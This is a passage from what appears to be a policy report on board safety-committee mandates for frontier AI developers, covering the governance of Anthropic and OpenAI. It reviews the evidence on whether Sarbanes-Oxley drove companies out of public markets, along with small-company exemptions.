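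None of these duties requires a safety committee, but Anthropic has one. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports from the S-1 that a safety and risk committee of the board "helps oversee model safety and security". Before each release, an internal team analyzes whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the release or restrict access. But under Anthropic's published safety policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, usually decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. The full board and the trust that elects most of its directors must both approve the assessment only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

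The board committee has oversight, but two executives normally make the decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. An audit committee has a stronger position because the law gives it the power to appoint and dismiss the auditor, whereas a board can generally dissolve a committee it created voluntarily.

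Going public made Anthropic's safeguards easier to examine. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early October, loops (2026) had to guess how shareholders might dissolve the trust because its founding agreement was not public. Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 less than three weeks later. Readers could then see, for example, that outside shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10 percent of a defined set of voting shares for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. Anthropic's total value was near $2 trillion after the IPO, so such a stake would probably cost $100 billion or more.

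### The legal forms that a statute would meet

Most of the listed developers are ordinary corporations, whose directors answer to shareholders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Thinking Machines are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

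The form does not require any committee, and only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests. To sue, they must own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but nobody outside has to check the report. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) promises an annual account and ends with comments from the trust, which is more than the law requires.

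A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped that status the next year. Companies could therefore easily avoid a board mandate that applied only to public benefit corporations, and the mandate would penalize companies that had committed themselves to a public purpose.

#### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic also has a purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages. It announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis,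 joined in April 2026.

That majority depends on the trust filling its seats. According to loops, one of the four was vacant in early October, so the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. Since the IPO, the founders have controlled the election of the other three directors through their special share.

The trust's power is indirect even with a full board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, so they influence a release mainly through the directors they choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

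A statute on safety committees would have to specify whether directors chosen by such a trust count as independent. One possible test is the audit committee rule, which bars directors who take fees from the company or are affiliated with it, but does not disqualify a director just because a controlling shareholder voted for them. Under that test, the trust's appointees could sit on a safety committee, and so could directors elected by the founders, if they had no job with the company and took no fees from it. A law meant to keep founders from choosing their own overseers would need a stricter rule.

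#### Control by a nonprofit and the capped-profit form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which could not sell shares to pay for computing power. In 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could receive, a structure called the capped-profit form. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get any profit beyond that.

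OpenAI ran its commercial business first through a partnership and later through a limited liability company, and neither type of entity needs to have a board of directors. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 sat on the nonprofit's board. A statute that required "every corporation that develops frontier models" to form a board committee could therefore have missed the entity that sold ChatGPT. The SEC's audit committee rule avoids this problem. If a listed partnership or limited liability company has no board, the rule applies to the board of the entity that manages it.

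In October 2025, OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose value has no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares but kept the right to appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker reports. None of the fourteen developers in the table now has a capped-profit form, so a new statute doesn't need a special rule for it. But a company could choose an unusual form again, which is a reason to define the board broadly, as the body that governs a developer, whatever that body is called.

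### The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI

To restructure in 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to oppose the plan. Both supervise charities and could have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets. They agreed not to object in return for conditions, several of which resemble a board mandate.

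The foundation's power over the directors is one condition in California's memorandum of understanding with the company. The memorandum also covers the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Without these powers, the committee could only check whether managers had followed rules they had helped to write.

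To protect the committee's independence, Delaware bars its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from sitting on the business's board, although he may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. Delaware also required the foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not directors of the business. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

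One private developer has a safety committee with express power to stop a release, and is legally obliged to keep that committee. Anthropic is listed, so the law requires it to have an audit committee but lets the company decide whether to have a safety committee. This is awkward for a statute that would cover only listed companies, because the private company already has the stronger safety committee on paper.

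The committee's role in practice is less clear. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee has to step in to change that decision. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to give out grants. But she thought it hard for people in the directors' position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can't easily judge how well a company governs itself when it doesn't have to publish much. If OpenAI went public, it would have to disclose more about its board, but investors would also have more at stake in each release.

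The conditions are a useful model for drafting, even though charity law applies to few other developers. They show that a short legal text can give a committee the power to stop a release, and that the committee can sit in a different organization from the managers it oversees. Their enforcement depends on two state officials. A statute could give a similar role to an agency and add penalties.

### Boards of parent companies and their AI units

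A listing rule binds the board of the company whose shares trade, which may be the parent of the unit that trains the models. Alphabet's directors oversee Google DeepMind as well as Google's search and advertising, cloud computing and driverless cars. SpaceX's directors oversee xAI as well as rockets and satellites. If Congress applied a safety committee rule to listed issuers in the same way as the audit committee rule, each parent company would need a committee, but the unit that builds its models would not.

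This arrangement makes sense for accounts because a parent company combines its subsidiaries' finances with its own, so one audit committee can oversee them all. The SEC's rule even exempts most subsidiaries that have listed bonds of their own, as long as the parent complies. Safety information has no equivalent process to bring it automatically to the parent's directors, so a committee at the parent could meet every quarter without hearing about a failed test at an AI unit.

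A committee inside the unit would be closer to the work, but it might not have much power. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1988, in *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern*, that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the interests of the parent and its shareholders. The parent can usually replace those directors at any time, or move a project to another subsidiary. Some units, such as Meta's AI laboratory, have no board because they are divisions of the parent rather than separate companies.

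After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with an independent board. They argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. No outside party had the power to insist on one, whereas the attorneys general could insist on conditions for OpenAI.

OpenAI's arrangement could be a model for dealing with subsidiaries. Its safety committee is part of the foundation that controls the business, and has authority over the business's releases. The committee's chair also attends the business's board meetings, so he doesn't have to rely on what managers choose to report. A statute could require a committee at the company that ultimately controls a developer, give it direct access to the developer's test results and staff, and let it stop a release by any subsidiary.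 For Google, that would be a committee of Alphabet's board, and for xAI, a committee of SpaceX's board.

This would add to the work of directors who already oversee several businesses, and few of them would be experts in AI. The law could require the parent to appoint some AI experts to its board, as Fan and Nguyen propose for startups. But founders control the votes at both Alphabet and SpaceX, so they could remove those experts unless the law also prevented it.

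## Do companies leave or avoid public markets to escape the rules?

Critics of board mandates argue that if a mandate applies only to listed companies, companies will escape it by staying off the stock market. This avoidance argument has four premises:

1. The mandate is costly to the company or to the people who control it.
2. Leaving the stock market, or never joining it, costs them less.
3. Companies therefore leave or stay out.
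4. The law then fails to bind the companies that legislators had in mind.

Most of the evidence comes from Sarbanes-Oxley, because several hundred companies gave up their registration in the years after Congress passed it. Carney (2006), in *The Costs of Being Public After Sarbanes-Oxley*, wrote that the costs of regulation now "clearly exceed its benefits for many corporations", and asked whether regulation was forcing honest, modest-sized businesses to consider leaving. The Congressional Research Service's *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Competitive Position of U.S. Stock Markets* (2007) reports that 24 of the 25 largest IPOs of 2005 took place outside the United States, a figure that critics of the act often cited. But that count includes companies that might never have chosen New York, such as China Construction Bank, a state-owned lender that held its IPO in Hong Kong.

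Companies can respond to a costly rule in several ways, and some of the early studies disagree because they counted different responses. A company goes private when a buyer acquires the public's shares and ends the registration. It goes dark when it stops reporting to the SEC but outside shareholders still own and trade its stock. A foreign company can withdraw from an American exchange and keep its listing at home. A private company can choose never to list.

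### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost companies

*The Cost of SOX* (Carney 2005), a set of slides for the SEC, reported that audit fees rose by 58 percent between 2000 and 2002 and that premiums for directors' liability insurance rose by 25 to 40 percent. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, so it can't explain most of that rise in audit fees. The largest expense came later, from section 404, which requires managers to assess the company's controls over its accounts and, at larger companies, an outside auditor to check them.

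Much of this expense is fixed, so it takes a larger share of revenue at small companies. Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley (2009), in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, quote a newspaper estimate that section 404 cost the average multibillion-dollar company about 0.05 percent of its revenue and some small companies nearly 3 percent. At those rates, a company with $5 billion in revenue would pay $2.5 million a year, and one with $20 million could pay almost $600,000.

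It is less clear whether the act was a net cost to public companies as a group. Investors might pay more for shares in a company whose accounts they trust. Researchers tried to measure the net effect from share prices on days when the act became more likely to pass. Some found that prices fell, and others found that they rose. Gates and Leuschner (2007), in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, reviewed the research for RAND and found qualified support for the view that the act hurt small companies, at least at first.

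An independent audit committee costs far less than complying with section 404, since the company mainly pays a few directors for extra work. Almost all the studies measure how companies responded to the whole act, so they can't show how many would have left public markets because of the committee requirement alone.

### Scandals, falling share prices and cheap credit

Companies that left public markets after Sarbanes-Oxley could have done so for any of several other reasons. Congress passed the law during a stock market slump that had begun with the collapse of internet companies in 2000, and low share prices make it cheaper to buy out public shareholders. Private equity funds, which buy companies with a mixture of investors' money and debt, also had ready access to finance. The frauds at Enron and WorldCom would have made courts, stock exchanges and investors more suspicious of every public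 company even without the law.

These causes are hard to separate in the yearly totals. By Carney's count, companies made 25 going-private filings in 1998, 65 in 2001, 59 in 2002 and 101 in 2003. The jump in 2003 fits the avoidance argument, but filings had already more than doubled between 1998 and 2001, before Congress acted.

Companies' own explanations don't settle whether they leave public markets to escape the rules. In a 2004 study by the finance scholar Stanley Block, which Kamar and colleagues describe, companies most often cited the cost of being public as their reason for leaving. But almost 40 percent of those that left after the act gave a different main reason, such as demands on managers' time, a lack of interest from analysts or thin trading in their shares. Managers may also prefer blaming regulation to admitting that investors had lost interest.

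### Going private

Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and firms' going-private decisions*, studied companies that went private between 1998 and May 2005 and found that the number per quarter rose after the act. Share price reactions to the act and to going-private announcements depended on how much each company stood to gain or lose from being public. The trend comes from comparing American companies before and after 2002, so it can't by itself separate the act's effect from the effects of the slump or cheap credit.

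Another problem is that their trend includes companies that had gone dark rather than private, meaning their shares continued to trade (Leuz, Triantis and Wang 2008, *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*). Leuz and colleagues found no increase after the act in their own sample of 436 companies that went fully private between 1998 and 2004.

Kamar and colleagues used foreign companies as a comparison group. They collected 3,089 acquisitions of publicly traded companies from 2000 to 2004, slightly more than half in the United States and the rest in 17 other countries. An American public company escapes Sarbanes-Oxley by selling itself to a private buyer, but not by selling itself to another American public company. If the act pushed companies out of public markets, the share of sales to private buyers should have risen more in the United States than abroad. This method, called difference-in-differences,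 removes any influence that affected all the countries equally, such as a worldwide fall in share prices.

The effect appeared only among small companies, those in the bottom quarter of their exchange by market value. The cutoff averaged about $18 million. The table gives the percentage of acquired small companies that had a private buyer.

| Where the acquired company traded | Before the act | After the act | Change |
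|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 54% | +14 points |
| All 17 other countries | 45% | 46% | +1 point |
| Canada and Western Europe only | 53% | 60% | +7 points |

Subtracting the foreign change from the American one gives an apparent effect of 14 − 1 = 13 points. The effect falls to 14 − 7 = 7 points if the comparison is limited to Canada and Western Europe, whose markets most resemble the American one. The raw result therefore depends heavily on which countries are used to represent America without the act. But after Kamar and colleagues adjusted for share prices, industry and other differences, the estimate was stronger for the most similar markets.

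Nearly all of the effect came in the first year, when the estimated chance that a small American company's buyer was private rose from 39 to 64 percent. There was no detectable effect after that, and none on larger companies at any point. The number of small American companies being sold also rose in the first year, from about 21 a quarter to 29. Most of the change involved investment firms rather than buyers in the same line of business, which suggests that the act led some owners to sell companies they would otherwise have kept.

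Small companies did not have to comply with section 404 in that first year, and the SEC kept postponing their deadline until at least 2008. Kamar and colleagues think the companies least suited to the new rules left quickly, before the full costs arrived. If so, the threat of a mandate can drive companies out of public markets before it takes effect.

Foreign companies are an imperfect comparison group. The American scandals led American courts, exchanges and investors to tighten their scrutiny at the same time as Congress, and subtracting the foreign trend does not remove the effects of that scrutiny from the estimate. Kamar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect. Some of the foreign companies also had shares in the United States and so came under parts of the act, which would make its effect look smaller. Other countries passed reforms too, such as Britain's audit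 committee requirements of July 2003, although the results were similar when Canada and Western Europe were excluded. The study also covers only companies that were bought, so it leaves out those that went dark.

Bartlett (2009), in *Going Private but Staying Public*, tested whether companies went private to escape the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Buyers often finance these deals with high-yield bonds, and a company that registers the bonds remains subject to most of the act. Buyers who wanted to escape it should therefore have switched to other kinds of debt after 2002. In 468 deals over the eight years around the act, Bartlett found no significant change in the overall use of high-yield bonds. Their use fell slightly in small and medium-sized deals and rose significantly in large ones. He concludes that the famous buyouts of the period, which critics had blamed on the act, mostly had other causes.

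The price of credit also affects how buyers finance a deal, so a strong bond market could have hidden some attempts to avoid the rules among large deals. Bartlett's test also provides little evidence about the audit committee rule, because a company with unlisted bonds escaped that rule just as completely as one that borrowed from a bank.

### Going dark

A company can go dark, meaning it stops reporting, without finding a buyer or spending much money. It can do so by filing a short form once it has fewer than 300 holders of record. A broker counts as one holder no matter how many clients it holds shares for, so a company with thousands of shareholders can qualify. Its shares then usually trade through the Pink Sheets, a quotation service for unlisted stocks.

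Leuz and colleagues identified 484 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004, about 300 of them in 2003 and 2004. They compared these with 2,061 companies that had few enough shareholders to go dark but kept reporting. After allowing for share prices, the number of IPOs and a general trend over time, they estimated that about ten more companies a month went dark after the act than before it.

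The timing makes a link to the act more likely. More companies went dark after the SEC proposed its rules for section 404 in October 2002, and fewer did so after February 2004, when the SEC gave companies more time to comply. There was no particular reason for scandals or share prices to change in step with the SEC's decisions. But all the companies were American, so some other American development with similar timing could explain part of the increase. The timing also suggests that companies were reacting to the cost of section 404 rather than to the audit committee rule, which didn't apply to the companies whose shares were already trading in the Pink Sheets.

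Even so, going dark was uncommon. The average company in the study had about a 2.8 percent chance of doing it in a given year, although every company in the comparison group was eligible.

Companies that go dark usually say that they want to save money, and many of those that Leuz and colleagues studied were small, indebted and close to financial distress. But the companies' share prices fell by roughly 10 percent on average around the announcement. If saving money had been the only reason, prices should have risen. The researchers suggest that investors may have taken the decision as a sign that the business was in worse shape than they had thought, or may have suspected managers and large owners of avoiding scrutiny so that they could pay themselves more or keep their jobs.

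The study found evidence for both. Companies were more likely to go dark if they had fewer independent directors, no institutional investors, or plenty of spare cash and few ways to invest it. Share prices fell less when shareholders had more protection, for instance because the company needed their approval to reduce the number of holders. After the act, financial distress became a weaker predictor of going dark and spare cash a stronger one, which suggests that some insiders were reacting to the extra scrutiny. Companies that went dark rarely published even inexpensive information on their websites afterward.

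Niagara Corporation, a maker of steel bars, shows how hard the motive can be to establish. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?* reports that its chief executive, Michael Scharf, blamed the "rising costs of staying public". The share price fell about 30 percent, to $3.64, soon after the announcement. Some observers speculated that Scharf wanted a low price so he could buy the company cheaply. The price later recovered to $6.25.

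Marosi and Massoud (2007), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, reached similar conclusions about which companies left. Companies with poor growth prospects, heavy debts, large insider holdings and few institutional investors were more likely to go dark, and Marosi and Massoud describe the cost of compliance as a driving force. Their first draft covered only 42 companies, all of which had left after the act, so it could not show whether the act had changed anything. They later enlarged the sample. Leuz and colleagues, who were studying the same question at the time, object that much of the analysis examines one characteristic at a time and does not distinguish leaving to save money from leaving to protect insiders.

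### Foreign companies on American exchanges

Foreign companies can avoid American rules more easily than American ones can, because they can list at home or in London instead. Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, studied 1,503 listings in the United States or Britain by companies from other countries between June 1995 and June 2006. They used the choices companies made before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to predict what similar companies would choose afterward. London is a useful comparison because it also protects investors well and faced many of the same global conditions, but listing there did not require a company to follow Sarbanes-Oxley.

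Large companies choosing between an American exchange and London's main market were as likely to choose America after the act as before it. Small companies became less likely to choose Nasdaq over AIM, London's lightly regulated market for growing businesses. Nearly half of the shift toward London occurred because the kinds of company that had always favored London made up more of the new listings, not because companies' preferences changed.

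Piotroski and Srinivasan estimated that the companies lost to London had a combined market value of about $36.5 billion. These companies were smaller and less profitable than those that chose America, and fewer of them used one of the largest audit firms. But other companies, worth about $24.6 billion, listed in America even though their characteristics made London more likely. Nearly all of these came from emerging markets. Investors may distrust a company from a country with weak courts, but the company can reassure them and raise money more cheaply by accepting strict American rules. Economists call this bonding. A strict mandate may therefore attract some companies and deter others.

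The study can't rule out other reasons for London's gains. AIM was growing and advertising itself abroad, and the European Union adopted common accounting standards, which made a London listing cheaper for European companies. The sample also leaves out companies that chose another exchange, raised money privately or decided not to list abroad.

*Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2010) compares 141 foreign companies that gave up a listing on a major American exchange and ended their registration between 2002 and 2008 with foreign companies that stayed. Until 2007, to end its registration, a foreign company generally had to show that it had fewer than 300 shareholders living in the United States, which many could not do. In March 2007 the SEC adopted a rule, effective that June, that let a foreign company leave if less than 5 percent of the worldwide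 trading in its shares took place in the United States. More than half of the 141 companies left under the new rule, 28 of them in its first month.

The companies that left had slower sales growth and were returning more money to investors than they raised, so they did not need new capital and had less use for an American listing. Doidge and colleagues also estimated how much Sarbanes-Oxley had hurt each company from its share price reaction to the act in 2002. By this measure, companies that were hurt more were no more likely to leave, which counts against the avoidance argument. But the estimate is rough because many things can affect a share price over a few days.

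Some evidence does suggest that companies leave to escape the rules. Companies that the act seemed to have hurt gained more when the SEC made it easier to leave in 2007. Marosi and Massoud (2008), in *You Can Enter but You Cannot Leave…*, concluded that the act had reduced the net benefit of an American listing, especially for smaller foreign companies. Hostak and colleagues examined 84 departures before the 2007 change and concluded that companies with weaker governance had left to avoid the act's governance mandates rather than its compliance costs. Their study is the most direct support for the idea that companies leave to avoid board rules themselves, but Doidge and colleagues found only limited signs of such motives in their sample.

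Researchers even disagree about whether the act hurt foreign companies in general. The legal scholar Kate Litvak found that the share prices of those listed in the United States fell on news that it would apply to them, whereas Doidge and colleagues found a weak effect at most. Litvak's *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* (2007) later paired each foreign company listed in America with a similar company from the same country that had not listed there, and compared how highly investors valued the two. This removes the effect of changes in the home country's economy, which a comparison between countries can't fully do. But companies choose whether to list abroad, so the paired companies may still differ in ways that the data don't show.

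The link between a company's size and whether it left also disappeared once leaving became easy. The typical foreign company that left under the 2007 rule had 19 times the assets of the typical one that left before the rule. Air France, British Airways and Bayer were among those that left under it. Large companies may have stayed longer partly because they couldn't meet the old conditions for leaving.

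### Companies that never list

Companies usually don't announce a decision against an IPO, so researchers have to infer their reasons from the number of companies that do list. The GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 2006 that Sarbanes-Oxley had little effect on smaller private companies except those trying to go public. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the private company discount* (2008) reports that buyers paid less for private companies, relative to public ones, after the act than before, possibly because a private company is worth less when going public becomes more expensive. The falling market and the scarcity of IPOs could have had the same effect.

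An average of 310 American companies went public each year from 1980 to 2000, but only 99 a year did from 2001 to 2012, according to Gao, Ritter and Zhu's *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?* (2013). They found little evidence that regulation caused the drop, although it was steepest among small companies, as would be expected if regulation were the cause. They argue that small companies have worse prospects on their own than they used to, because a large company can bring a new product to market faster and sell it alongside others, so founders often do better by selling their company than by listing it. In support, they show that small companies that went public became less profitable over time and had given investors poor returns for three decades. Compliance costs could account for part of the later fall in profits, but not for the poor returns of the 1980s and 1990s.

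The decline in listed companies also began too early for Sarbanes-Oxley to have started it. Their number peaked at about 8,000 in 1996 and had fallen to about 4,100 by 2012. In *The U.S. Listing Gap* (2017), Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz used data from other countries to show that the United States had far fewer listed companies than its wealth and legal protections would predict. Low numbers of new listings explained a little more than half of the gap. An unusually high rate of delisting explained the rest, mostly because other companies bought the listed ones. They ruled out the reforms of the early 2000s as the explanation because the gap had begun to open before them. Unlike the date of the peak, their estimate of the gap depends on how well a few national characteristics predict the normal number of listings.

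Ewens and Farre-Mensa's *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020) focuses on the supply of private money. Before 1996, a company that sold shares privately to investors in several states had to comply with each state's securities law. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 removed most of this burden. It also let investment funds take money from many more wealthy people and institutions without registering as public funds. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that more private capital then reached mature startups, which could grow larger than all but a few earlier private companies. Founders, who often prefer to keep control, used their stronger bargaining position to stay private for longer.

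They present the 1996 law as one of several causes, and their evidence doesn't exclude a smaller role for Sarbanes-Oxley. But on their account, many companies stay private because Congress made private fundraising easier, and might stay private even if public companies had no audit committee rule. If so, repealing such a rule would bring few of them to the stock market.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

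Most of the companies that left American markets because of Sarbanes-Oxley were small, and some were worth less than $20 million. The cost of an audit committee and section 404 compliance is trivial for a frontier AI developer. SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026 with the act in force, so for both companies the benefits of listing outweighed the burden of its requirements. Nothing in their circumstances suggests that audit costs had kept them out, though they might have listed earlier under lighter rules.

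A safety committee could be much more expensive if it had the power to stop a release. Suppose it costs $10 million a year to run, and once delays a model by three months when that model would have earned $1 billion a month. The delay costs $3 billion in revenue, 300 times the committee's annual running costs. Unlike an audit fee, this cost grows with the company's sales. The largest developers could therefore have the strongest reason to avoid such a mandate, the reverse of the pattern under Sarbanes-Oxley.

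Executives might also dislike the committee because it would reduce their power. In the going-dark studies, companies with weak boards were more likely to leave public markets, which suggests that this motive is real. A developer's founders might accept high compliance costs but refuse to let outside directors overrule them on a product launch.

The need for capital gives companies a reason to join or stay in public markets despite the rules. Doidge and colleagues found that foreign companies left when they no longer needed outside money, and frontier developers need enormous amounts of it. But private investors have put more money into OpenAI than any IPO has ever raised, so the need for capital is less of a reason for a developer to go public than it once was for most large companies.

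Raising money privately has its own drawbacks. Investors and employees eventually want to sell, and a large private company has to arrange sales for them while limiting who can buy. OpenAI's postponed listing shows that a developer can tolerate this for some time. Altman's reasons for waiting concerned shareholder pressure rather than the burden of any board rule, so removing a mandate would not have addressed them.

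For a developer that has already listed, leaving would be difficult:

- To go private, a developer as valuable as Anthropic would need a buyer with extraordinary resources.
- To go dark, it would have to get below 300 holders of record, including employees who own shares directly.
- It could give up its listing and remain registered with the SEC. That would be enough to escape a mandate that, like the audit committee rule, binds only listed issuers. Its shareholders would then have to trade in a thinner market and would probably accept a lower price.

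Foreign developers can more easily list outside the United States, as Zhipu and MiniMax did in Hong Kong. For American developers, the most practical way to avoid a mandate that applies to listed companies is to delay an IPO, which is also the response researchers find hardest to measure.

How much such avoidance matters depends on whom the rule protects. When a company goes fully private, its outside shareholders sell their shares and have little further need for the rule's protection. A company that goes dark keeps its shareholders but gives them less information, so the law stops protecting some of the people it was meant to protect. Kamar and colleagues add that it could be beneficial for small companies to leave if they were prone to fraud. This reasoning does not apply to harm from AI models, because a developer that leaves the stock market can still release models to the same public.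 If careless developers were the most eager to leave, the mandate would mainly bind careful developers, which need it least.

Avoidance also mattered less under Sarbanes-Oxley because the law covered thousands of companies, and most of the market remained under its rules after a few hundred left. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so even one that stays private, as OpenAI has, would leave a large gap in a mandate that covered only listed companies.

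## Exemptions for smaller companies and their effects

Small companies were the most likely to leave public markets after Sarbanes-Oxley, and complaints about cost led Congress and the SEC to exempt many of them from part of section 404. Section 404(a) requires managers of every public company to assess its accounting controls, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also record it. But more than half of public companies are exempt from section 404(b), which requires an outside auditor's check, called attestation.

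The audit committee rule has no comparable exemption. A company listed on Nasdaq with $20 million of shares in public hands needs a committee of independent directors, just as Microsoft does. The exchanges make only modest allowances for size. Nasdaq requires at least three members, while NYSE American, an exchange for smaller companies, accepts two independent members from a company that the SEC classes as a "smaller reporting company". The one-year phase-in after an IPO is available to companies of any size.

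### The thresholds in force

The main measure of size is public float, the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold. A company calculates it once a year, using the share price on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. Companies with a float of at least $75 million have needed the attestation since 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act.

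In 2020 the SEC added a revenue test that exempts many companies with a larger float but annual revenue below $100 million. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) gives the example of biotechnology firms, which can spend years developing a product before selling anything.

Emerging growth companies, a class Congress created in the JOBS Act, are also exempt for up to five years after an IPO. A company loses this status early if its annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion, it issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years, or it enters the SEC's top size category. Emerging growth companies accounted for more than 80 percent of American IPOs from 2012 to 2024, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Encouraging Local Emerging Ventures and Economic Growth Act of 2025* (2025), so most companies go public without needing the attestation.

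The table shows the thresholds in force in late 2026. The SEC's category names refer to deadlines. "Accelerated" filers must publish their annual reports sooner.

| Public float | Annual revenue | SEC category | Attestation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $75 million | Any | Non-accelerated filer | No |
| $75 million to below $700 million | Below $100 million | Non-accelerated filer | No |
| $75 million to below $700 million | $100 million or more | Accelerated filer | Yes, unless it is an emerging growth company |
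| $700 million or more | Any | Large accelerated filer, after a year of reporting | Yes |

A company that has risen above a size threshold must fall well below it to return to the lower category. A large accelerated filer keeps that status until its float drops below $560 million, and an accelerated filer until its float drops below $60 million or it passes the revenue test. This gap keeps a company near a threshold from changing category every time its share price moves.

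### What the attestation costs

GAO studied audit fees at 96 companies from 2019 to 2023. In the year a company lost its exemption, its fee rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, and then generally leveled off. The sample does not represent all public companies, and audit fees do not include the time a company's own staff spend on the work.

In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), the finance scholar Peter Iliev estimated the early cost of complying with section 404 by comparing companies just above the $75 million line with companies just below it. A company with a float of $80 million had to comply but should otherwise resemble one with $70 million in most respects, so a sudden difference at the line probably comes from the rule. He found that section 404 raised audit fees by 98 percent. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2022), Ewens, Xiao and Xu applied this figure to the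 median fee that companies of that size had paid before the act, about $135,000, to estimate an increase of about $132,000 a year. Iliev also found that companies subject to section 404 reported their earnings more cautiously, and that compliance on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

His estimate covers all of section 404, because companies below the threshold did not yet have to provide even the managers' assessment. It also dates from the period when compliance cost the most. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) reports that SEC staff found in 2011 that costs had fallen significantly after regulators simplified the auditing standard in 2007.

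Direct costs like these are the usual reason for exempting small companies. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025), two accounting researchers, told a House subcommittee that regulation also has important indirect costs, which may be unrelated to a company's size. If so, an exemption based on size would miss some of the companies that the rules burden most.

### Companies that stay small

Comparing companies above and below an exemption threshold is reliable only if they do not choose which side they are on. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies did choose. It compared companies below the $75 million threshold between June 2003 and December 2005 with slightly larger companies that had to comply with section 404.

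The exempt companies invested less in property, equipment and acquisitions. They paid more cash to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second fiscal quarter, just before the one day each year that determined their category. These patterns were weaker at companies further below the $75 million threshold, which had less reason to worry about crossing it. The tactics seem to have worked, since the companies that used them were more likely to be under the threshold the next year.

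Gao and colleagues did not try to establish why managers did this. The managers may have thought that section 404 would cost shareholders more than it was worth, or they may have wanted to keep auditors from looking too closely at how they ran the company.

Ewens and colleagues disagree with Gao and colleagues about how companies kept their float low. They too found higher payouts and more bad news in the second quarter, but no significant change in investment or in the share of stock that insiders held. In their data, companies mostly replaced shares with debt and ran the business as before. They also doubt that managers used second-quarter earnings to lower the float, because companies usually announce those earnings after the quarter has ended. If Gao and colleagues are right, some companies gave up factories and acquisitions to stay exempt, which is a larger loss to the economy than the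 extra debt that Ewens and colleagues found.

### How bunching reveals the cost of a rule

An excess of companies just below a legal threshold is called bunching. Ewens and colleagues use bunching to estimate what a rule costs, reasoning that a company will sacrifice more to stay under a threshold if the rule that applies above it is more expensive. Their method does not rely on companies' own estimates, which managers may exaggerate in the hope of lighter regulation.

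Suppose a rule applies to companies with a float of $75 million or more. Before the rule took effect, there were four companies in each $1 million range of float. The table compares the number of companies in each range before and after.

| Float | Companies before the rule | Companies after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $65–70 million | 20 | 20 |
| $70–75 million | 20 | 50 |
| $75–80 million | 20 | 0 |
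| $80–85 million | 20 | 10 |
| $85–90 million | 20 | 20 |

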